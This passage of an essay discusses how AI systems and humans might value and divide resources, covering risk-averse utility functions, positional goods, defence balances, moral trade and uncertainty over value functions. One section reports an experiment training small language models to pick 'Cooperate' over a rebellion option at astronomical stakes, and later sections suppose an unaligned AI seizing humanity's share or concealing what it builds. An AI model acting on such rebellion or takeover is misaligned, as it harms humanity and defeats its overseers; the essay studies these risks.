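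That works against accidents, but a blackmailer can threaten something worse. Every 69 additional red paperclips double the disvalue, so the blackmailer can cancel the effect of the payment by threatening to make just a few more. Capping the disvalue would make the AI harder to blackmail, but its choices would then depend on its wealth, which the exponential function was meant to prevent.

Because the function has no lower bound, it is also dangerous in an AI that cares directly about human welfare. Such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a hellish future. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against giving this kind of caution to an AI whose only goal is to maximise welfare. An AI can be cautious about its own pay without being cautious in the same way on humanity's behalf. If it manages the future for people who value resources linearly, it should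 not treat a second galaxy as worthless.

### Does caution carry over from small stakes to large ones?

Developers can train AI systems on real gambles for a few dollars, but not on real opportunities to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned in small gambles extends to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on choices with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes, where "Cooperate" was the safe option and the alternative represented rebellion.

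| Training method | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45% |
| Copying examples of cautious answers | about 65% |
| A related method called tie training | about 67% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | about 46% |

The change is impressive because the stakes differed by 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger versions of Qwen and in two models from other families. The training did not significantly lower scores on a test of general knowledge. The researchers also trained a model to score other models' reasoning. It rated cautious reasoning above reasoning that was too bold or too timid in every pair they tested, though recognising a cautious answer is easier than choosing one.

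A cooperation rate of 67% is far too low for safety. An AI that cooperated at that rate would have less than a 2% chance of cooperating every time if it had ten independent opportunities to rebel. The models were also much weaker than today's leading systems, and they answered questions about imaginary prizes. An AI that knows it has a real chance of taking over may behave differently.

The caution also partly spread to choices about computing time, money for a user and the number of lives saved. That is encouraging if the aim is an AI that reliably avoids gambles. But someone who thinks saving twice as many lives is twice as good would want an AI that is cautious about its own wealth and risk-neutral about lives, and training on money alone may not produce that combination.

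## When relative standing matters more than the amount

The linear, logarithmic and bounded functions depend only on how much humans have. But people also want *positional goods*, whose value to their owner depends on how much others have.

The economist Fred Hirsch made the idea famous in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* quotes his definition, which covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that get worse as more people use them. Only one person can be the richest, only one family can own the house at the tip of a headland, and only the fifth member of a committee split two against two has the deciding vote. A quiet beach stops being quiet once everyone can afford to go there. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the book, Fred Hirsch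 argued that no amount of growth can satisfy people's wishes for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. As these wishes become more important, extra output does less to satisfy people.

### How far growth can compensate

Suppose people care about both the amount they hold, sG, and their share, s, and give the share a weight of w:

V = (1 − w) × ln(sG) + w × ln s = ln s + (1 − w) × ln G

Humans now hold nearly everything, so s and G are both 1 and V is zero. A given loss of share lowers V by the same amount whatever the weight w, but growth raises V by only (1 − w) × ln G. Humans are as well off as today when s = G^(w−1). The table shows this break-even share.

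| Weight on the share (w) | Thousandfold growth | Growth by 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10⁻²⁰% |
| 1/3 | 1% | 2 × 10⁻¹³% |
| 1/2 | 3.2% | 10⁻⁹% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At a weight of one third, humans with 1% of a thousandfold economy are ten times richer than now and no better off.

On a bounded view, losing most of humanity's share of resources matters far more if the share itself has even a small weight. Suppose V = (1 − w) × (1 − 1/c) + w × s, where s is the share humans keep, w is the weight on that share, and c is the amount they have as a multiple of today's. If total resources grow by a factor of 10²², the amount term is practically at its ceiling whether humans keep 1% or everything, so dropping to 1% lowers V by 0.99w. If w is only 0.1, that is 9.9% of the maximum value, compared with 10⁻¹⁸% of the possible gain if the share has no weight. More growth can't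 reduce the loss. If w is above one half, no amount of growth makes up for losing nearly the whole share.

### Surveys of income and rank

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they could buy half as much but would earn more than everyone else.

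The formula gives a rough weight for these answers if relative income replaces the share. Choosing the first world halves a person's own income, which lowers the value by (1 − w) × ln 2. It also moves the person from earning half as much as others to earning twice as much, which adds w × ln 4, or 2w × ln 2. The first world is therefore better for anyone whose w is above one third. About half the respondents chose it, so the typical weight would be around a third. The choice was hypothetical, though, and people who chose the first world might well take the higher salary if an employer offered it.

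How much people care about rank also depends on the good. Robin Hanson's *Mea Culpa* summarises several of these studies. In the 1998 study, respondents cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence and least about rank in holiday time. In a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway, rank in health and safety was among the things that mattered least. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the approach in France and found mostly consistent results. So if future wealth goes mainly into longer and healthier lives, a smaller share should bother people less than the income question suggests.

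Rank plays a larger role in data on how people feel. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, followed 8,944 Americans between 1987 and 1994 and compared their happiness, which they rated from 1 to 7, with average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income, and the effect was strongest for people who socialised often with their neighbours. Taken literally, this puts w close to 1, because a pay rise for the whole area would make nobody happier. Studies in poorer countries are more mixed, perhaps because a neighbour's success there is also a sign that things are improving.

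Economists have argued about the same question for countries since 1974, when Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones but that average happiness had not risen as the country grew richer. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 that people in richer countries are happier on average, and that happiness rises with the logarithm of income about as steeply between countries as within them. Easterlin and colleagues answered that, over periods of ten years or more, countries that grow faster do not become happier faster. If Easterlin is right, thousandfold growth might leave people about as happy as they are now. If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, the absolute amount matters across the range of incomes countries have reached, but that range is much narrower than a factor of a thousand.

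### Scarce goods in an economy run by AI

AI may shift spending towards positional goods by making everything else cheap. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that people will spend more on exclusive goods and on services whose value depends on the human who provides them. In one experiment the essay describes, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, picked at random, could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone. In another, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21% to one made with AI, apparently because people assume AI can always produce more.

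Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) cites the record 159 million people who attended concerts promoted by Live Nation in 2025. This is weaker evidence that people value exclusivity, since concertgoers share the event with thousands of others.

In his essay on labour for Forethought, the economist Philip Trammell doubts that scarce human services will come to dominate spending, because inventors keep finding substitutes for scarce goods. Original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales, for example, fell from more than half in 1940 to under a fifth today. Many of the goods that will stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, have nothing to do with human labour. Trammell also expects some of the rich to compete to own impressive businesses, or simply to be richer than one another. People with that last aim can never have enough resources, because whatever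 they own, a rival might own more.

But in *At least you're likable*, Willemyns replies to Imas that in a world where human presence is the scarce good, people would not have to rank everyone on the same scale. For example, a town with a best baker, a best goalkeeper and a best singer could have three people at the top instead of one.

### Do people compare themselves with AI?

If AI systems take a share of everyone's resources evenly, nobody's rank among humans falls. Suppose people put a weight of one third on relative standing, and humanity keeps 1% of an economy that has grown a thousandfold. If they compare themselves only with other people, their relative standing is unchanged, and being ten times richer adds 2/3 × ln 10, or 1.54, to V. If they also care about humanity's standing relative to AI, they gain nothing. Somebody who cared *only* about rank among humans would not mind whether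 humanity kept 99% or 1%. So Luttmer's result is no evidence that losing resources to AI would make people unhappy, and it may be evidence that they would hardly notice.

People mostly compare themselves with those they know. Luttmer's results suggest that they compare themselves with neighbours, and Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik found in 2010 that Europeans most often compare their incomes with those of colleagues. Few people feel poor compared with a pension fund, even though it owns far more than any of their neighbours. Chess is also encouraging. Computers have been better than the world champion for decades, but Trammell notes that people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch machines.

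However, AI systems that own property and work alongside people might seem more like colleagues than pension funds. People can also care about the rank of a group they belong to. According to Hanson's summary, Solnick and Hemenway's respondents chose relative standing more often for public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than for private ones. Citizens of an empire may resent its decline even while their own incomes rise, and some people could feel the same about their species. None of these surveys included questions about AI, so the weight people would put on humanity's standing is unknown.

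The loss may also fall unevenly. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish *concentration*, in which wealth or power becomes more unequal, from *permutation*, in which people change places in the ranking. They think AI makes extreme forms of both more likely, partly because it could shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. If a few people owned all the AI systems, humanity would keep 100% of resources, yet most people would fall further behind than if everyone lost the same fraction to AI.

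### A share as protection

Someone who doesn't care about status can still need a large share for safety. Frank (2005) gives the example of famines in early human societies, when there was always some food and the people with relatively high holdings ate while others starved. If ten people bid for food that can feed only nine, the poorest goes hungry, and would still go hungry if all ten had ten times as much money. Frank suggests that this is why evolution favoured a concern with rank.

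The modern equivalents include weapons, cybersecurity and lawyers. Trammell calls these *contest goods*, because their value depends on how much one side has compared with the other. Suppose humans need only 1% of resources to satisfy nearly all their wants, and an AI system holds the other 99%. The value of the human share is then roughly the chance that humans keep it. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that the AI took it, humans would have a 37% chance of still holding it after 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance after 10,000. Stars last for billions of years, so humans would need either an extraordinarily reliable AI or some means of defence.

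How much a larger share of resources helps depends on the contest. Trammell imagines lawsuits in which both sides already spend so much that the evidence decides the outcome. More money adds nothing there, so a party with 1% of resources may do fine. In a war between forces so large that luck plays no part, the bigger side always wins, so even a party with 49% of resources would lose.

### Drexler's case for stable defence

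In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler writes that growth makes wide gaps in wealth compatible with a high standard of living for everyone. This eases concerns about status to some degree, he says, but the wish for power over others remains a problem. He is more optimistic about security, claiming that one party's resources need not threaten another and that defence can be stable even when holdings are very unequal.

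He gives no argument for this there, but later essays set out the conditions. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that parties need effective defences and ways to verify that nobody is about to strike. He expects AI to supply both, by building defensive systems quickly on a huge scale and by letting inspectors detect threats without exposing other secrets. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that rivalry is least dangerous when defence is stronger than attack and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

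In a simple model, the share of resources a group needs to be safe depends on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose an attacker needs k times the defender's resources to win, and both sides can use everything they have. A group with a share s is safe against everyone else combined if k × s is greater than 1 − s, so it needs more than 1/(1 + k) of the total. If an attacker needs as much as the defender, the group needs more than half. If an attacker needs 99 times as much, the group needs just over 1%. If an attacker needs only a ninth as much, the group needs more than 90%.

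*Coercive Cooperation* also scores the outcomes for two great powers. If they cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. A power that cared only about these payoffs would need a better than 97.5% chance of success to justify trying to dominate. Drexler admits in a footnote that the scores may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If those joys added 50 points to the winner's score, the threshold would fall to 78%, so a desire for status can make everyone less secure.

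Drexler's case rests on people being able to steer AI. He describes AI as a resource that institutions direct through limited tasks. That description fits a small country beside a large one when both have obedient AI systems, but not an unaligned AI that holds 99% of resources and has aims of its own. The defences must also be in place before an attack. Drexler's example is an AI system that watches gene synthesis everywhere to stop engineered pandemics, and he concedes that surveillance on this scale could lead to dystopia. Humans with 1% of resources would have to monitor the other 99%, which they could do only if the AI allowed it. Even two human powers with steerable AI might fail to reach stable defence, because their institutions prepare for victory and neither trusts the other.

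Others doubt that defence will have the advantage. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that defenders must obey the law while hostile AI systems do not, and that losing in one domain may be enough to lose everywhere. If defences in cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure each had an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only 86%. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior national security leaders and still found the effects of AI too uncertain to say which vision of the future is right. Even *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says Drexler leaves economic concentration and the ways such a world could fail underexplored. Nobody can currently estimate k reliably, and depending on its value, the share humans need for safety could be 1% or 90%.

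### Majority, veto or rights

Concerns about power and safety usually support a fixed threshold rather than the proportional-share criterion, which requires only that humanity keep its starting share. If resources bring votes and a simple majority decides, humans keep full control when their share falls from 60% to 52%, but can lose all of it when their share falls from 52% to 48%. Under a two-thirds rule, anyone with more than a third can block a decision. A larger share may not always bring more power. If three blocs hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two of them form a majority, so the smallest has as much power as the others. The smallest bloc loses all its power if the two large ones merge, which is a serious danger for humans facing AI systems that can coordinate.

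Secure rights could protect humans whatever share of resources they hold, and would be worth more than extra galaxies to people whose wants can be fully satisfied. But someone has to enforce those rights. AI systems that feared one another might want strong property rules to protect themselves, and might extend those rules to humans. A single AI with 99% of resources would have no rivals to fear, so it would lack that reason to uphold them.

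A proportional standard makes more sense for contests in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources spent, as might be true of some efforts at persuasion. Each percentage point of the resources lost then lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point. The standard also makes sense for people who judge their standing by what they used to have. They would find it worse to fall from 99% to 50% than to have held 50% all along. That is a reason to spare the generation that lives through the fall, but it doesn't apply to people born later, who would never have known anything else.

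### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Shares add up to 100%, so humanity can raise its share only by lowering somebody else's. If AI systems value their share as much as humans value theirs, moving a tenth of resources from AI to humans benefits humans exactly as much as it harms the AI systems, and an impartial judge would see no improvement. Solnick makes a similar point in Harvard Magazine about cosmetic surgery, saying that people who have it raise the standard for everyone else. She and Hemenway wonder whether it is ever possible to help someone without hurting others.

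This objection is weaker if the AI systems have no welfare or don't care about rank, because then low rank can harm only humans. Developers could perhaps build AI systems that don't care about rank. But if AI systems can suffer from low status as people do, humanity's wish to rank above them is no better a reason for an unequal split of resources than their wish to rank above humanity.

The objection applies much less to protection. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that competition over position often imposes large, tangible losses, not just hurt feelings, on people who can't easily avoid them. He proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges. An arms race has the same structure. If humans and AI systems each spend 40% of their resources on weapons and both cut this to 4%, the balance between them stays the same and each side frees 36% of its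 resources for other uses. Both sides can also be safe at once if defence is strong enough, whereas only one can hold the larger share.

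## Dividing resources between satiable and unlimited values

When people want different things from the universe, a suitable division may give each of them nearly all they could hope for. Someone who wants a flourishing Earth has little use for a galaxy ten billion light years away, while someone who wants as many good lives as possible can use that galaxy as well as any other and loses almost nothing by leaving the Milky Way alone. This doesn't work when goals directly conflict, as when two people both want to be the richest.

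Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses this pair as its main example of *moral trade*, in which people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. One group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense eutopia, while a group of total utilitarians settles every other galaxy within reach. Each group then gets a future close to the best it can imagine, and this could happen even if one group were a small minority.

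### What makes a trade possible

Two parties with different value functions can both gain from trading resources only if something else also differs, such as where the resources are, when they become available or how certain each party is to get them. If the parties hold fixed amounts of one uniform resource, moving some of it from one to the other always leaves the giver worse off, even if only slightly.

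Suppose two parties have equal claims to 20 billion galaxies, and each party scores outcomes from 0, if it controls nothing, to 1, if it controls everything. The satiable party gets up to 0.9 from the Milky Way, in proportion to the share it controls. It gets up to another 0.1 from distant galaxies, but this value levels off quickly, with d distant galaxies worth 0.1 × d/(d + 1). The linear party values all galaxies equally. The possible arrangements score as follows.

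| Arrangement | Satiable party | Linear party |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each gets half of every galaxy | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Satiable party gets the Milky Way and 100 distant galaxies, linear party gets the rest | 0.999 | 0.999999995 |

Both parties prefer the trade to the coin toss and to the even split. Compared with the even split, the satiable party gives up almost all its distant resources in exchange for the other half of the Milky Way.

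How much the satiable party loses depends on what it starts with. If it already owned the whole Milky Way and half of everything else, it would score almost exactly 1, and the trade in the table would lower its score by 0.001. The linear party could then leave it a million distant galaxies instead of a hundred. The linear party would give up only 0.005% of its possible value, and the satiable party's loss would shrink to 0.0000001. Almost any favour would make up for that loss. For example, help with defence that lowered the risk of losing the Milky Way by one in a million would be worth nine times the loss.

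Forethought lists other differences between groups that could make trade possible. Some groups want rocky planets to live on, some want to benefit people who are alive now, and some don't mind the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. The same resources can also serve two sets of values at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both very happy and very wise. Advanced AI might make such deals easier by finding them and by enforcing contracts that nobody would trust today.

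### A small share for humans

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom propose giving humans 0.01% of resources and digital super-beneficiaries the other 99.99%. For a total utilitarian, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as giving everything to humans, because the super-beneficiaries would make the world so rich.

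The second figure depends on the value function. With the bounded function 1 − 1/c, a 0.01% share provides 90% of the possible gain once the economy has grown 100,000-fold. With a logarithmic function, it provides only 60% of the gain after the economy grows by a factor of 10¹⁰, and 82% after a factor of 10²². Reaching 90% would take growth by a factor of 10⁴⁰, far more than the reachable stars could support if output rises in proportion to energy use. So the compromise is as good as Shulman and Bostrom suggest only for people whose wants level off.

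They recommend it partly as a hedge. People who don't know whether the interests of digital minds should dominate can avoid the worst mistake in either direction while giving up very little. They would also include measures against the efficient mass production of suffering, since humans can thrive without it and nearly every moral view opposes it.

Such an agreement would be hard to keep. Unlimited copying of digital minds could drive incomes below what humans need to survive, and equal voting rights would give digital minds control of taxes and property because they would far outnumber humans. Once these minds exist, simple utilitarianism implies that they should also get the 0.01% of resources reserved for humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, including when they design their successors.

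That raises the question of whether it is fair to design minds to consent. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any special rule for digital minds by asking whether people would accept it for humans in the same position. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict reproduction, so a similar limit on digital minds need not be unjust. Designing digital minds' loyalties is harder to defend by this test. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object if parents engineered that respect into an embryo's genes.

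### Sorting values by distance

A *stratified utopia* extends the two-way split to many kinds of value. Ordinary human life continues on and around Earth. People with greatly extended lifespans or artificial bodies live further out, and simulated societies lie beyond them. The furthest zones hold whatever is best according to the most demanding theories of value, which might be unrecognisable to people today. People who want the zones near Earth mostly don't mind that these contain a tiny part of all resources, and those who want the outer zones are willing to wait the billions of years it takes to reach them.

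Dividing the future by time would be less attractive than dividing it by distance, because it would impose a deadline. If ordinary values governed everything for a million years and more unusual ones then took over, the people living on Earth at the changeover would lose their world.

This division works only if people's wishes can be separated by distance, and some can't. Followers of two religions can want the same hill. A person might want both a mechanical body and a life in Paris. Someone who thinks wild nature is full of terrible suffering can't ignore the forests that a neighbour thinks sacred. This conflict is milder if she cares about the total amount of suffering, since most of what she could prevent would be far from Earth. The hardest cases involve people who object to something wherever it happens. For example, someone who believes that simulated minds can be tortured would object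 to such torture even in remote galaxies.

The near and far zones would also have to stay separate for billions of years. A linear group that controlled nearly everything would have little incentive to break the agreement, because seizing the Milky Way would increase its resources by only one part in 20 billion. But the satiable group would have almost no power to punish a breach, so it would have to rely on that weak incentive or on the defences and rights discussed earlier.

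### Where trade fails

Trade helps much less when both parties have linear values. Each wants as many galaxies as possible, wherever they are, and will use every one for whatever it considers best. Value per unit of resources may be fat-tailed, meaning the best uses are far better than the rest, so a compromise between the two parties' preferred uses could be nearly worthless to both. Forethought adds that trade can help even less when the parties' values are similar. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

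Threats could do more damage than failed trades. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, and Bob will probably wish Alice had never existed whether he gives in or refuses. If the same resources can produce a hundred times as much harm as good, using 0.1% of resources to carry out threats would cancel a tenth of the value of everything else. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

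Forethought thinks that if nobody could make such threats, trade could secure most of the achievable value on every kind of view it considers except the linear ones. MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering arguments like these, he raised his estimate to 5–10%.

Concentrated power is another obstacle, because people can't trade on behalf of values that nobody in power holds. If one person in a thousand holds a particular view, a randomly chosen group of ten rulers has about a 1% chance of including anyone who holds it, while a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include someone who does. Even with wide participation, a majority could ban something that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly, such as the creation of digital minds.

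Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another reason to spread power widely. Suppose everyone can spend one unit of resources on a private project worth 1 to them, or on a shared cause where each unit is worth 0.01 to every person. A person acting alone will choose the private project. But if 1,000 people agree to fund the shared cause, each gets 10. With ten people, the same agreement would give each only 0.1. People need to be able to act together to get this gain, for example through taxes, so Forethought also warns against a future in which everyone controls a separate domain and answers to nobody.

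### Who bears the loss of the last tenth

Trade changes who bears the loss when humanity's share shrinks. Suppose meeting satiable wants takes 0.01% of all resources, and humans have agreed to meet them first and leave the rest to people with linear values.

| Share humanity keeps | Left for linear values | Loss to people with linear values |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.99% | none |
| 90% | 89.99% | 10% |
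| 50% | 49.99% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 99% |
| 0.01% | nothing | 100% |

People with satiable values lose nothing in any row. If they made up 95% of the population, a referendum on giving away a tenth of the universe might pass easily, and nearly everybody would be as content afterwards as before. The remaining 5% would lose a tenth of what they hoped to achieve. Popular satisfaction with a smaller share is therefore poor evidence that little of value has been lost. The minority could pay the majority to vote against the giveaway, and the price should be low, but they would have to make the offer before the decision became irreversible.

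Without trade, the loss would matter less on a linear view. Suppose the 95% owned 95% of the stars and left most of them empty. If every owner lost a tenth of their stars, people with linear values would lose 0.5% of all resources, and the other 9.5% would have gone mostly unused anyway. On a linear view, each percentage point of humanity's share is therefore worth more the better people are at trading. Someone who expects humans to divide the stars sensibly has more reason to worry about losing some of them to an unaligned AI.

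People with linear values also want very different things. Some might want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then altruists would control about 1% of the resources left after satiable wants are met, assuming equal holdings. Losing a tenth of the universe would still reduce what they could achieve on their own by about a tenth, but most of the lost stars would have gone to projects they didn't value.

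### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be rich

Some trades are possible only while the parties are uncertain. For example, nobody will insure a house that is already on fire. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the period before AI transforms the economy, when nobody knows who will control the new wealth.

In the paper's main example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so on a base-10 scale winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. The contest is therefore worth 2 to each country, the same as 100 units for certain. An agreement to split the total evenly would give each country 5,000.

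The two powers would together need only 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. That surplus shrinks as one side gains an advantage over the other.

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Surplus from a deal, as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. If one side's chance is 99%, it would insist on at least 91% of everything, and the other would accept as little as 0.01%. Waiting for more information therefore tends to shrink the gains from a deal. If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will raise one side's chance to 90%, the surplus above both sides' minimum shares will fall from 98% to 60%, whichever side the news favours. The stronger side can expect its bargaining position to improve if it waits, but the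 weaker side can offer it enough to settle now and still be better off.

As in the ten-country race, two powers with linear values would gain nothing from a deal. If only one had linear values, it would accept anything above about 5,000 units, while the other would accept anything above 100. The linear side could get up to 99% of the total, and both would still prefer the deal to the contest.

Private individuals could make similar agreements that depend on how large the total turns out to be. Suppose Annie values resources linearly and Bob values them logarithmically, and there is an even chance that the economy takes off. Each will have 100 units if it does and 10 if it doesn't. Bob promises Annie 30 units if it takes off, and Annie promises Bob 8 if it doesn't. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. For Bob, the gamble was worth as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the agreement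 raises that to 35.5. Such agreements move resources towards people with linear values in the futures where total resources are largest. In the richer future, Annie would own 65% of the pair's combined wealth instead of half, so a later loss to AI would fall more heavily on people like her.

When people bargain also affects what they will settle for. Many people want a home, good health and security far more than anything else, and beyond that have a mild but steady wish for more. Forethought points out that if they bargained now, those basic goods alone might give them most of what they want. Once they were rich, they would already have those goods, and no modest amount could satisfy their remaining wish for more.

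One reason to distrust early bargains is that people may sell something whose value they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became very rich. Forethought suggests safeguards, such as a rule that nobody can commit more than 10% of their future claim, and a way to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Courts might not enforce contracts over income that doesn't exist yet, which would limit the damage from bad deals but also prevent many good ones.

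No court could enforce an agreement between two great powers. Once one side was confident of winning, it would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and sanctions would not stop it. Forethought considers having both sides grow in step, so that neither could win by cheating once, or having them jointly build an AI-run force to enforce the terms. They could also begin with an agreement covering only the next 20 years, but they might then race to be the stronger party when it expired. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. A treaty between humans and an AI would face the same enforcement problem, and the AI might be much better at hiding what it was building.

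### Bargains with larger universes

Wei Dai's *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014) applies the idea of early agreements to uncertainty about how much computation the universe can support. In its example, there is an even chance that the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computer operations and an even chance that it can support incomparably more. Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist, agree that Tom will give Eve his entire $1 million if the universe turns out to be small. If it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom gains too, because money could do vastly more good in the large universe.

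Now suppose Tom and Eve are two parts of one person's values. When physicists thought unlimited computation might be possible, the linear part should have agreed to give up influence if computation turned out to be limited, in exchange for more influence if it turned out to be unlimited. Under present physics, computation appears to be limited, so the linear part should now give way if the person ought to honour the deal. Someone who accepts this argument would have little reason to mind losing a tenth of the stars, even if part of them believes that value is proportional to resources.

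The obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. The argument depends on the principle that people should keep agreements they would have been wise to make before learning the relevant facts. Dai found the conclusion counterintuitive and doubted both the principle and our understanding of how it would apply to humans. Dai later accepted in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) that a total utilitarian may reject the argument.

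A person could also resist it by honouring only the deals that the parts would have made if they had always had today's evidence. The linear part would then have known that the universe was small and would have kept its influence there. This keeps present choices from depending on outdated physics, but it also gives up the gains from insuring against what one might learn. A simpler response is to spend more on the distant future after learning that the universe is large and less after learning that it is small, because the money does more good in a large universe. This requires no imaginary contract, and it doesn't imply that the linear part should give up all its influence in a small universe.

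Even real deals of this kind have limits. Forethought considers Ava, who thinks there is a 10% chance that resources can do 100 times as much good as usual. She could sell everything she would own in the ordinary case and buy resources for the other case at fair odds. If q is the chance of the important case and m is how much more good resources do there, the trade multiplies her expected impact by

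m / (qm + 1 − q)

For Ava, this is 9.2. The result stays below 1/q, or 10, however large m becomes, because she can't concentrate her resources any further. With a single trading partner as rich as she is, she can at most double what she owns in the important case, so each additional unit achieves less once she has bought most of what others will sell. But a small trader with twice Ava's resources would still have twice her impact, so the limit doesn't make a linear view satiable.

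If infinite value or control over much larger universes is possible, the best use of the stars may be to find out how to get it. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* imagines a superintelligence using some fraction of the universe's resources for that search, and Salamon made a similar suggestion about an AI whose ambitions exceed known physics. Research often has diminishing returns, so 1% of the stars might be enough for nearly all the useful research, and even people with linear values would then lose little if humanity kept only that much. This argument fails if the search ends in a bargain that requires humans to give up the stars themselves, since twice as many stars could then get them twice as much.

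## Deciding when unsure which value function is right

Someone might think it equally likely that value is proportional to resources and that it levels off. Suppose humanity keeps 1% of the 10²² reachable stars. It then achieves 1% of the possible value on the linear view, and 99% on a bounded view where 10¹⁸ stars produce half the maximum value. The average is 50%, but averaging makes sense only if both views measure value in the same unit.

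Nothing guarantees that the numbers from different value functions share a common scale. A value function only represents a ranking of outcomes and gambles, and multiplying all its numbers by 1,000 leaves that ranking unchanged. But if the linear view's numbers are multiplied this way, the average across value functions follows the linear view almost entirely. Philosophers call the choice of a common scale *normalisation*.

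One way to avoid the problem is to follow whichever view seems most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result then depends on how one counts views. In their example, someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% sure of egoism. Egoism wins because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. Bounded views can lose in the same way, since each possible ceiling makes a slightly different view. The rule also ignores how much is at stake. Someone 51% sure of the bounded view above would give up 99% of the stars to cut extinction risk by one percentage point.

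### Three views and one average

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides her confidence equally among three utilitarian views. One sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, another limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
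| Common-sense eutopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense eutopia, a flourishing society that stays small, has an average value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, across the three value functions. Someone who gives them equal weight should therefore prefer it to a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, unless the gamble has a better than 53.3% chance of success. On the unbounded view alone, she should take the gamble if its chance of success is above one in 10,000.

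This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. The assumption is easy to miss because 0 and 1 look like natural endpoints for a scale. If the gap were 10,000 times as important on the unbounded view, common-sense eutopia would have 0.026% of the average value of the best future, instead of 53%.

### Other ways to set the scale

One could equalise the gap between the worst and best futures, or between the worst future and extinction, instead of the gap between extinction and the best future. Another method equalises the *variance*, which measures how widely each view's values spread around their average. This requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each outcome.

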